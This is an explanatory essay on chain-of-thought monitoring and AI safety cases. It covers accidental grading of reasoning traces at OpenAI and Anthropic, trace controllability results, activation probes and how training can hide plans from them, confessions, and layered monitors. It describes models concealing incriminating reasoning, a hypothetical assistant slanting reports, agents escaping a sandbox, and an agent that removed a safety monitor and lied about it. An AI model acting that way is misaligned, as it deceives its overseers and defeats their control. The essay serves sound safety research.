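OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that the company has a policy against directly grading its reasoning models' traces because it had shown that this can teach them to leave out incriminating thoughts. A grader here is usually another language model that reads a record of the run and produces a score that feeds into the reward. Under the policy, the grader for a sales report could read the report and check the spreadsheet but shouldn't read the assistant's reasoning.

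In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a similar rule for AI developers generally in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines on the evidence a company should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. They cover only reinforcement learning, not how companies use a model afterwards.

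Findings from traces can still influence training through the people who read the traces. If a trace shows the assistant noticing that the grader checks only the grand total, an engineer can make the grader check each supplier's figures too. A slanted report then scores badly whatever the trace contains. The OpenAI guidelines likewise recommend cleaning up training data and adjusting graders so that models lose reward when they exploit a test.

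Some less direct uses of the findings bring back the original problem. Suppose the developers discard the ten reports with a written plan instead of penalising them. The remaining 90 reports average 7.04, and the two slanted reports with no written plan still score well above that. Training would then reinforce slanting only where the assistant hadn't written down a plan to do it.

Even repairing the grader has a milder form of this effect. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against the cheating developers observe may push a model towards cheating they are less likely to notice. Engineers can fix only the loopholes they find, so the remaining ones will tend to be those that the traces didn't reveal. However, an engineer who acts on a few dozen findings applies far less pressure than a grader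 that scores every run.

### Graders that saw traces by accident

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have let traces reach their graders without meaning to, or without having clearly decided against it. Anthropic's first case, with Claude Opus 4, seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on traces. A technical error later exposed traces in less than 0.01 per cent of samples from Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. A separate error, which went unnoticed for much longer, exposed about 8 per cent of traces in the training of Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A reader of the Redwood post quoted an explanation that the problem was confined to a few areas, including office work.

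Redwood Research thought that a few hours of checking would have caught the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9 per cent chance (1 − 0.92^100) of including at least one. For an error that affects one episode in 10,000, the chance is about 1 per cent. An automated test could work better for rare errors. It would alter only the trace and check whether the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation. If it does, the grader is reading the trace.

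In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its traces free of such training. OpenAI then built a system to detect such training and found it in its own past runs. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5 per cent of training runs. Outsiders had judged OpenAI partly by how openly its models wrote about misbehaving, but that openness turned out to be a poor indicator of whether a grader had seen the traces.

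OpenAI found no clear drop in monitorability. The graders' access to the trace had no easily measurable effect on the scores they gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected parts of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on its monitorability score.

OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft of its analysis and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis, and its author writes that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or specific for OpenAI's methods to detect. In the review's hypothetical example, a model mentions a power-seeking aim in 0.1 per cent of the affected runs,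 and the grader marks it down only in those runs.

In a million training runs, that would be 15,000 runs with the affected grader and 15 mentions of the aim. The model might learn to stop mentioning it while its traces otherwise stayed the same, so a monitorability score based on flattery and cheating at code would not change. The review describes something of this kind as plausible but unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 3 per cent. OpenAI's staff also thought the particular scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

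In that case, monitoring could still detect a harmful act by the model, since the trace would probably still reveal it, but the developers would have lost a warning about the model's objective. Training on traces can therefore harm the search for a learned objective, which may appear in traces only rarely, more than it harms the detection of misbehaviour as it happens.

How much grading it takes to cause such damage is uncertain. OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on properties of traces, such as how confident they sounded. All but one graded more samples than any of the released models had been exposed to, and the properties still didn't change much. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties that OpenAI tested, but points out that others may change faster. The question is also harder for outsiders to answer because the scale of OpenAI's training is confidential.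 Even a tiny fraction of it could plausibly exceed all the training in most published experiments on the subject.

### Pressure that reaches the trace indirectly

Hiding the trace from the grader doesn't fully protect it, because the same network writes the trace and the answer. If training penalises the assistant for writing "this will please the supplier" in its reports, the assistant may become less likely to write it in the trace too, an effect researchers call spillover. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover has affected OpenAI's models more than accidental grading of the trace did, and advises against focusing too much on the rule against showing graders the trace.

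Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models write out noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because of spillover. He thinks Anthropic's models don't separate thinking from answering very strictly and sometimes think in the answer itself, so training on their answers would amount to training on their thoughts. He expects this to mainly affect what a model tends to write when it doesn't need the trace, rather than its ability to do difficult reasoning without one.

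Training on traces can also pass faults from one model to the next. Developers often begin training a new model on outputs from an earlier one, so if the earlier model learned to leave certain thoughts out, the new one may do the same. A grading error in one model's training could therefore affect later models even after developers have fixed it.

Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, cite other work that found concealment after penalties on the content of reasoning, after supervision of outputs alone, and in models that had learned about a monitor from their early training data. In their own experiments, training that only gave a model more control over how it writes its trace also caused concealment.

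### Can a model shape its trace on request?

Controllability is a model's ability to make its trace follow instructions. A model that can't control its written reasoning probably can't disguise it either, even if it has a motive to. Deliberate evasion is hard to elicit, so researchers test whether models can follow harmless instructions about their traces and treat success as an early warning.

The standard test, CoT-Control, comes from Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026). It contains more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a question from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain relevant words or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that comply, so a model can answer every question correctly and still score zero. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) recounts the original finding that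 models readily followed such instructions in their final answers but mostly failed to in their traces.

Long traces are harder to control than short ones, because there are more chances to slip. Suppose a model has a 99 per cent chance of obeying an instruction in each sentence, independently of the others. It would comply throughout a trace of ten sentences about 90 per cent of the time, but throughout one of 100 sentences only about 37 per cent of the time. A model that simply writes less would appear more controllable, so OpenAI compares models at similar trace lengths. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the results were:

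| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI reports these results only for the test's three question-answering benchmarks, but found that they correlate closely with results on the full set. The increase appeared in all three benchmarks and across eight types of instruction. The UK AI Security Institute also found a large increase, from 48 per cent of samples for Sol to 93 per cent for Astra. These are overall shares, so Astra's shorter traces may explain part of the difference.

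In one of OpenAI's examples, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to follow the instruction, then didn't follow it. Sol wrote less and resorted to symbols. Astra complied from the first word and solved the problem. In another example, the instruction was to think about anything except a history question, and Astra described a sunlit desk and then answered the question correctly. The second example may be as much evidence of unwritten computation as of control, since Astra evidently didn't need the trace to recall the answer.

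OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of Astra's traces, though such grading would be an obvious explanation for the model's control over them. It doesn't attribute the difference from earlier models to architecture either. Astra's controllability rose especially during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI is still investigating the cause and hopes to find out whether it can reverse the increase in future models.

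These claims are hard for outsiders to check, and OpenAI had missed accidental grading before. Still, its new detection system makes a large undiscovered error less likely. If OpenAI is right, the problem is harder to fix than a faulty grader, because a company can't easily give up reinforcement learning on outcomes, which is how it makes its models capable.

A model that can follow such instructions won't necessarily hide anything. Yong and colleagues tested the connection by giving a small model much more control over its traces, without training it on any examples of evasion. On tasks with a hidden second goal, its monitorability score fell from 0.94 to 0.68 without any instruction to hide the goal, and to 0.22 with one. The drop without instruction was less than half as large when the hidden goal required written reasoning as when it didn't. Greater control can therefore make traces less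 informative by itself, but we can't tell from a small, specially trained model how much this has happened in Astra.

### Training on what a tool finds in the activations

The earlier proposals called for training on findings from inside the network. An assistant can act on a thought it leaves out of its trace, but that thought must still be represented somewhere in its activations, so training on these findings might seem to avoid the problem.

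A simple probe shows why training can still defeat the tool. Suppose the activations at one layer are a list h of 4,096 numbers, and a probe estimates the chance that the assistant is planning a slanted report as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of 4,096 fixed weights and b is a fixed number. The estimate depends only on how far h extends in the single direction given by w. A change in any of the other 4,095 independent directions leaves p exactly the same. Training that lowers p may remove the plan, but it may also move the information about the plan into directions that the probe ignores, while later layers learn to read it from there.

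Training against a tool that reads the network's internals has the same problem as training against a trace, because it rewards both not having the plan and not showing it to the tool. The result depends on which of these training finds more easily. Moving the information to where the tool can't read it requires coordinated changes in several layers, whereas leaving a sentence out of a trace can be a small change in behavior. A tool that covered more of the network would leave fewer places where the plan could go undetected, but no current tool covers nearly enough to make not having the plan the only option.

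The way developers apply the finding also matters. If they add the probe's score to the reward as a single number, the model can learn to fool the probe only through trial and error. If they instead calculate how each activation affects the score and adjust the weights accordingly, the calculation shows precisely how to lower the score, including in ways unrelated to honesty. Relaxed adversarial training would probably work much better with the second method if the probe were perfect, and fail faster if it weren't.

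Redwood Research states that training against either traces or interpretability tools substantially reduces what they can reveal. It makes the point in passing and doesn't describe an experiment, so the claim is better supported for traces than for interpretability tools.

OpenAI already applies classifiers to activations during reinforcement learning. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the classifiers check every token the model writes and refer possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The whole monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the activity it covers. Used this way, the classifiers flag problems but don't grade the model, which preserves their value for the same reason that hiding traces from graders preserves the value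 of the traces.

A laboratory with several tools could train on one and keep another back to check the result. If the first tool's measure of deception fell and the second tool's didn't, the developers would have reason to suspect that the model had learned to hide deception from the first tool. But the check is weaker when the tools are similar. Two probes trained on the same examples of deception may ignore the same directions in the model's activations, in which case the model could hide deception from both in the same way.

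### Rewarding openness

Developers could try to reward openness instead of penalising bad thoughts. OpenAI's plans include training methods that encourage monitorability without encouraging concealment, though it says it is uncertain whether its efforts will be enough.

The confessions project is one attempt. After a task, the model writes a separate account of whether it did what it was supposed to do, and training rewards this account only for honesty. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of that training, makes a preliminary comparison with trace monitoring, and discusses the method's limitations.

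A confession doesn't affect the reward for the task. In the earlier example based on Saunders's objection, the assistant lost 7 of its 9 points by explaining a slanted report and gained only a 3-point bonus. If the developers separate the two rewards, the assistant keeps its 9 points for the report and gets 3 more for admitting the slant. It then always gains by admitting the slant, and the developers can leave the trace out of the reward altogether.

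Someone still has to judge whether the confession is honest. An admission is usually easy to check, because a grader who reads "I left out the price rise" knows where to look. A false denial is harder to catch, since the grader has to find the missing price rise without help, and each false denial it accepts trains the assistant to deny. Separate rewards also don't discourage slanting, because a slanted report still earns more than a fair one. If the developers deduct points for what the assistant confesses, they give it a reason to keep quiet again.

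The incentive also depends on the assistant wanting reward. An assistant that favours a supplier for its own sake might give up the 3 points if it expected its developers to respond to a confession by removing that preference. Confessions may therefore be better at exposing ordinary cheating than deceptive alignment, unless training makes honest reporting a habit before the assistant develops such an objective.

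Developers can also ask a model to be open without training it to be. Yong and colleagues instructed their more controllable model to state any hidden goal or outside influence in its trace. This recovered much of the lost monitorability, and in one test the model became easier to monitor than the original. When OpenAI asked Astra to be more monitorable on impossible coding tasks, however, it didn't seem to help, although a monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when it was asked to be less monitorable. This suggests that relying on a model's cooperation is risky, but the evidence comes from a single evaluation.

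Companies can also measure monitorability without rewarding it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was evaluating monitorability both during training and before deployment. It could use the results to choose between training methods. If it trained eight versions of a model and kept the one with the most informative traces, the choice would carry at most three bits of information, since 2^3 = 8. That is far less pressure than a reward on every run, so it is unlikely to teach the chosen version to disguise its reasoning in elaborate ways. Such weak selection also has limited benefit, because choosing among eight versions can't produce a transparent model if training tends to make all eight conceal the same thing.

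## Which safety arguments survive when only written reasoning can be read?

Nobody can read most of what a large model computes, but before each training run and each release, somebody has to decide that the model is safe enough. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies support these decisions with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic sketched several such arguments in 2024. It considered a mathematical guarantee of safety probably infeasible and aimed instead for arguments that other people could check, and that would ideally set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

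OpenAI applied the idea of safety cases to training in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The guidelines recommend that developers track how often a model recognises tests, set thresholds that block further work, use a live monitor that can pause a training run, and keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers.

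A company could follow all these practices and still have no argument that its model is safe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a large improvement on current practice but doubts that they would provide a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries in particular about OpenAI's approach of listing risks, which can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

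Company documents and the proposals of 2018 to 2020 contain six arguments that could provide the necessary link between the practices and the conclusion. Some depend on knowing what a model computes without writing it down, while others depend only on knowing that it can't compute very much that way.

### Complex sabotage needs written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues, and OpenAI have all made versions of this argument:

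1. Sabotage that could cause a catastrophe takes long and careful planning.
2. A model can't do that much planning without writing it down.
3. What it writes includes the incriminating part, in words that a monitor can understand.
4. The monitor notices, and someone stops the model in time.

Therefore, a laboratory that monitors traces can prevent catastrophic sabotage.

The claim that planning has to be written down is about unwritten computation, but developers don't need a transparency tool to read that computation. They can rely on the claim as long as opaque serial depth stays low and models do badly on hard tasks when they can't write out their reasoning.

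However, the limit can change quickly. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that, as of March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its trace only 0.3 per cent of the time at a length of 10,000 characters. OpenAI called such results encouraging. The accompanying study found that one kind of reinforcement learning reduced this control more than tenfold.

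Six months later, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of medium-length traces, and its control had grown during reinforcement learning. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the trace lengths differ. But a safety case that relied on the March findings would have been out of date by September, and developers have to retest this part of the argument for every new model.

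Developers also have to make sure that the model is trying. If it deliberately fails a test of what it can do without written reasoning, they will underestimate that ability. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore calls for measuring the ability after substantial extra training on similar tasks, which makes it harder for a model to hold back.

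The claim that the trace will include the incriminating reasoning is weaker. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can need its trace to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced the answer. The argument holds only if the model needs written reasoning for the sabotage itself, not just for the rest of the task.

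How much planning a catastrophe takes depends partly on what people let the model do. If the assistant can only write reports, ruining the company would probably take a long series of consistent distortions. If it can also approve payments, one bad approval might be enough, which the assistant could decide on in a single pass. A company can therefore strengthen the argument by limiting how much damage any one action can do.

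### Letting outsiders check the limit

People outside a laboratory can't check how much reasoning its models can do without writing it down. OpenAI has said that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but it has published neither figure. Redwood Research proposes that companies work with outside evaluators to publish verified reports on the opaque serial depth of their models. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood wants prototypes included partly because a company can abandon a hard-to-monitor design more easily at an early stage.

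The evaluators might not need to see the designs. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough if employees could also report false statements to the evaluator. A company could give each depth as a multiple of an openly available model's, calculated by the same method. If it reported that its most widely used model was 1.8 times as deep as a public one, outsiders would learn roughly how much room there was for unwritten reasoning without learning how many layers the model had.

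Measured depth hardly rises when several agents share stored activations, yet this sharing may let them communicate in ways that nobody can read. Redwood therefore wants companies to disclose whether their agents use stored activations to communicate or keep memories.

It also suggests comparing a model's ability without written reasoning to its overall ability. Suppose past models gained one point without written reasoning for every two points overall. If a new design gains four points overall and six without written reasoning, the latter gain is three times what the trend predicts. This comparison could reveal a change like Astra's, in which a modest difference in depth accompanied a large rise in what the model could do without writing.

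Companies would also share what they know about how monitorable their models are, and outside experts would review the evidence and run their own tests, perhaps every six months. In one kind of test, a model tries to complete a side task without a monitor catching it. Testers would first simply ask the model to do this and later train it to do it better, since a model that seems bad at hiding may be holding back.

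Redwood proposes that each company publish a policy stating which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design can still be monitored, and how it will weigh performance against monitorability. It concedes that these disclosures would reveal some intellectual property. The reports would help outsiders judge whether a model could plan a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. They would be less informative about small acts of sabotage, which a model may be able to plan even under a low limit on unwritten reasoning.

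### Monitoring is one layer among several

OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, and Korbak and colleagues also recommended monitoring as an addition to other safeguards. The argument has only two premises:

1. Each safeguard stops a good share of misbehaviour.
2. The safeguards usually fail in different cases.

Therefore, very little misbehaviour gets past all of them.

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI in August grouped its safeguards into monitoring, alignment and security. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what the model can reach. Alignment and controls built into the product become more important as the model nears release and gains access to real systems.

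Suppose two layers each miss a share m of misbehaviour, and either can raise the alarm on its own. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 20 per cent and the failures are independent (ρ = 0), together they miss 4 per cent. If ρ is 0.5, they miss 12 per cent. If they always fail in the same cases (ρ = 1), they miss 20 per cent, and the second layer adds nothing.

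The formula doesn't apply to layers that work in sequence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's monitoring system, in which probes first screen the model's activations. An AI reviewer then reads the activity they flag, plus a random 5 per cent of the rest, and passes suspicious cases to an AI investigator. If the probes and the reviewer each missed 20 per cent independently, they would together miss about 35 per cent, because most misbehaviour reaches the investigator only if both flag it. OpenAI reduces this loss by tuning the probes to flag as much as possible, but the sequence is useful mainly because it saves computing power.

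By late October, OpenAI was sending its frontier reinforcement learning runs and its employees' coding traffic directly to the reviewer, without using the probes first. The system it described in August had classifiers checking activations during training. The reviewer reads conversations, reasoning and tool use, so for models still in training, whose alignment OpenAI trusts least, whether an alarm is raised depends on what the model writes and does.

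Reading both the trace and the actions has an advantage that the formula doesn't show. Redwood Research points out that a model could do obvious harm that took little reasoning if nobody watched its actions, or carefully plan harm that was hard to see if nobody read its reasoning.

Deleting the company's accounts takes little thought but is obvious from the actions. A fraud that will survive an audit takes a lot of thought, though the actions may look ordinary. In these cases one monitor tends to succeed where the other fails, so ρ could be close to zero or even negative. Leaving out a price rise is hard for both monitors to catch, because it takes little thought and looks like an honest mistake. As models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, more kinds of misbehaviour will resemble the missing price rise, and the two monitors will fail together more often.

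Some safeguards also rely on the same evidence. OpenAI has mainly used traces to judge whether its alignment training worked, so a model with misleading traces could both appear well aligned and escape the monitor. Anyone who counted alignment and monitoring as independent safeguards would therefore overestimate the protection.

Sandboxes fail for different reasons than monitors do, so a monitor can still work when a sandbox fails. In September, a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. In the Hugging Face incident, the sandbox failed in tests that no monitor covered.

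A gap in the monitoring software can also disable several layers at once. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Neither a probe nor a reviewer in the monitoring system can flag an action that never reaches it. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

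A laboratory can estimate ρ by planting misbehaviour and recording which layers miss each case, but only for misbehaviour that its staff know how to plant. A deceptive model, unlike an accident, might look for the cases that every layer misses. The argument therefore supports the claim that monitoring reduces risk, but nobody has shown by how much when a model is trying to get past all the layers.

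### Traces help developers investigate and repair

Traces can also make models safer over time, because developers learn from what went wrong. OpenAI makes this argument, and Redwood's Greenblatt made part of it when he said how much the Hugging Face investigation had relied on traces:

1. Developers notice when a model misbehaves.
2. Its traces help them work out why.
3. They fix the cause before a failure from which nobody can recover.

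Therefore, each failure leads to a safer model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. None of the existing evaluations had covered these failures, and the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it used the failures to create new evaluations and improve the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

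Not every trace has to be faithful for this to work. If the assistant has left out price rises in 50 reports and ten of the traces explain why, those ten may be enough. If they point to a careless grader, developers can test that explanation by changing the grader, training again, and checking whether the omissions stop, including in kinds of report they hadn't investigated.

Developers can test a fix to the monitoring in a similar way. Business Today reports that in OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox.

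It is harder to tell whether a repair removed the cause of a fault when unwritten computation can't be read. The assistant may stop leaving out price rises because it now aims at accuracy, or because it has learned that people notice this kind of omission. The difference may matter little if the assistant was only exploiting a careless grader, but if it secretly favours a supplier, the developers may have taught it to find another way to help that supplier.

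Investigators also need records they can trust. OpenAI's guidelines suggest storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can edit later. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) recounts an OpenAI disclosure from October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Such an agent might also tamper with a record of its own behaviour if it could.

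Mowshowitz wants companies to treat a model's attempt, or even its intention, as an incident, even if nothing came of it. An intention that the model drops may appear only in its trace, so this rule would give developers more cases to learn from before anyone gets hurt. But if managers judged teams by their number of incidents, the rule could reward a team simply because its model wrote less.

The repair argument holds up well for failures that people notice and can recover from, but repair offers little protection against a model that would misbehave only once, when the damage could not be undone.

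### Clean traces show that a model is aligned

Few people state this argument outright, and Korbak and colleagues warn against it. It is tempting all the same when a company reports that its monitors flag very little. OpenAI includes Astra's lower number of serious flags in its evidence that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The full argument would be:

1. A misaligned model would sooner or later write something incriminating.
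2. Developers have read a great many of this model's traces and found nothing incriminating.

Therefore, the model is aligned.

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean record should reassure them:

odds of misalignment afterwards = odds before × P(clean record if misaligned) / P(clean record if aligned)

Suppose the developers initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 9. Assume that an aligned model always leaves a clean record. If half of misaligned models also leave one, a clean record lowers the odds to 1 to 18, or a 5.3 per cent chance. If nine in ten do, it lowers the odds only to 1 to 10, or 9.1 per cent.

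| Share of misaligned models that leave a clean record | Chance of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

To lower the chance that a model is misaligned from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the developers would have to be confident that 99 out of 100 misaligned models reveal their misalignment in their written reasoning. Reading more traces won't justify that confidence if some misaligned models never write down any evidence of it.

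Nobody knows the share in the left-hand column, which depends on how much a misaligned model can think without writing. Researchers can build models with planted objectives and count how many reveal them, but those models may not resemble one that became misaligned by accident. The share probably rises as models do more unwritten reasoning, and a clean record then becomes less informative even if the monitor is as good as before.

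An incriminating trace is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose half of misaligned models leave such a trace at some point, as do 2 per cent of aligned models, perhaps while playing along with a fictional scenario. Finding one would then raise the chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to about 74 per cent. A monitor can therefore give developers a good reason to stop a release even if it never gives them a good reason to go ahead.

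OpenAI added a similar caution to Astra's system card six days after the release. The card now states that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that when a model can misbehave without thinking out loud, monitoring may catch some misbehaviour but isn't strong evidence of safety on its own.

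### Inspection rules out deception before release

The earlier proposals aimed for a stronger guarantee. In the simplest version that Hubinger described, developers inspect the finished model and start again if they find a problem:

1. If the model were deceptively aligned, the inspection would reveal it.
2. The inspection reveals nothing.
3. The model doesn't later change in a way that matters.

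Therefore, the model isn't deceptively aligned, and it's safe to release.

Hubinger doubted that one inspection would catch a deceptive model. Developers have even less reason to expect it to when they can read only the model's written reasoning, since the model may not write down why it is behaving well. They can look for the motive itself with tools that read activations, but in the best audit so far these tools uncovered a planted motive in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts.

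OpenAI's system card says that Astra's results underscore the importance of auditing methods that go beyond the trace. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects current auditing methods to degrade further and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them. He called for leading developers to agree on shared norms and transparency standards for testing such models and for red-teaming safety cases before first use. Red-teaming a safety case means having people try to break its argument.

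Outside evaluators have begun to examine a more modest argument. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims:

1. Training didn't give the models an incentive to subvert oversight.
2. Strong tests don't get them to subvert it.
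3. They haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can investigate the incentives by studying training data and graders, without reading the model's computation. But a model can learn an objective that training never specifically rewarded, like the assistant that learned to agree with the client's spreadsheet. Tests that fail to produce subversion are less reassuring if the model recognises that it is being tested. And if monitors couldn't detect the reasoning behind an attempt, a lack of recorded attempts might only mean that nobody had noticed them. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether monitors can detect this reasoning, which again depends on how much a model can plan without writing.

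Two of the other evaluators will look at different evidence. Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers to study models' internals during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged.

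### The overseer keeps pace with the model

Christiano and Hubinger hoped that people could use trusted models to oversee more capable ones:

1. A person with help from trusted models knows whatever a new model knows that bears on whether its behaviour is acceptable.
2. This stays true as models become more capable.
3. That knowledge lets the overseer judge what the model would do in situations nobody has tested.

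Therefore, developers can trust each new model, even on unfamiliar inputs.

Laboratories already use models to oversee other models. OpenAI, for instance, had Sol read the traces of Astra, a more capable model. This can work because following a plan in plain words is usually easier than devising it, so written reasoning lets a weaker overseer keep up with a stronger model for longer. But the reasoning helps the overseer only with what the model writes down. If the model notices that a report misrepresents the prices on 300 invoices and doesn't mention it, the overseer has to find the problem by checking the invoices itself.

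Traces help less with untested inputs, because a trace exists only once the model has received the input. Developers could read many traces and still not know what the assistant would do with a kind of spreadsheet that no client has sent yet. A live monitor gives them a chance to react when such a spreadsheet arrives, but it doesn't let them judge in advance how the assistant will handle it.

According to the Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the full potential acceleration in pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He thinks a surge of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

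Pachocki (2026) proposes holding models back until oversight catches up. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA quotes his suggestion of common limits that nobody would cross until monitoring reached a concrete milestone, such as "a successor to CoT monitors". Eight days later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

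OpenAI promised not to let monitorability fall below a certain limit, but it hasn't defined that limit, and a limit on perplexity wouldn't define it. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in a trace makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Later training could also make traces less informative without making the underlying model worse at predicting text.

A checkable pledge might require a monitor to catch at least 80 per cent of planted sabotage while wrongly flagging no more than one harmless run in a thousand, even after testers have trained the model to evade the monitor. These numbers are invented, but figures like them would let outsiders tell whether OpenAI had kept its promise. Competitors would also have to accept similar limits, or a company that stopped would lose ground to them. OpenAI cites the cost of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards,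 but the Vanguard USA found no mention of another developer agreeing to Pachocki's proposal.

### How far should a laboratory rely on traces?

People who defend trace monitoring mostly argue that it works now and that, as Tomek Korbak has remarked, it has no good substitute. Hubinger, who had built his versions of the earlier proposals around transparency tools, is now at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 position paper, as did Nanda. The paper recommended monitoring traces alongside existing safety methods, and predicted that turning interpretability into reliable, practical tools for overseeing agents would take further breakthroughs. A laboratory that waited for those breakthroughs would miss misbehaviour that it could catch today.

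Critics mainly object to using traces as the foundation of a safety argument. Barez and colleagues reject the assumption that a trace explains an answer, and Küsters doubts that examples of successful detection show much about protection across millions of records. Mowshowitz goes further in doubting safety cases, because he thinks the whole set of safeguards would be inadequate for a sufficiently advanced system. These objections are strongest against using clean traces as proof of alignment, and much weaker against using traces to investigate failures, where an occasional informative trace is enough.

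Researchers also disagree about how much to give up to keep traces informative. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. Korbak and colleagues thought a firm commitment to preserve traces in their current form might rule out better methods. They thought a developer might reasonably supervise a model's reasoning if doing so made the model much better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor.

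If a developer trains on a model's reasoning and then finds fewer bad thoughts in the traces, it is hard to know whether the model is better aligned, because the training has also changed the traces used to check it. Tests of behaviour could provide some independent evidence, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. A tool that reads activations could provide more evidence, if it were reliable and the developer hadn't trained against it too.

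The length of time for which traces can support a safety case depends most on how quickly unwritten reasoning improves. On AISI's mathematics test, the time horizon without a trace rose more than eightfold from Sol to Astra, to about half an hour. Another increase of the same proportion would take it to more than four hours. The test measures mathematics rather than sabotage, and the Astra figure may be too high. But after another such increase, a developer who argues that a dangerous plan is too long for a model to work out without a trace would have to make that argument again for a model that can plan at much greater length.
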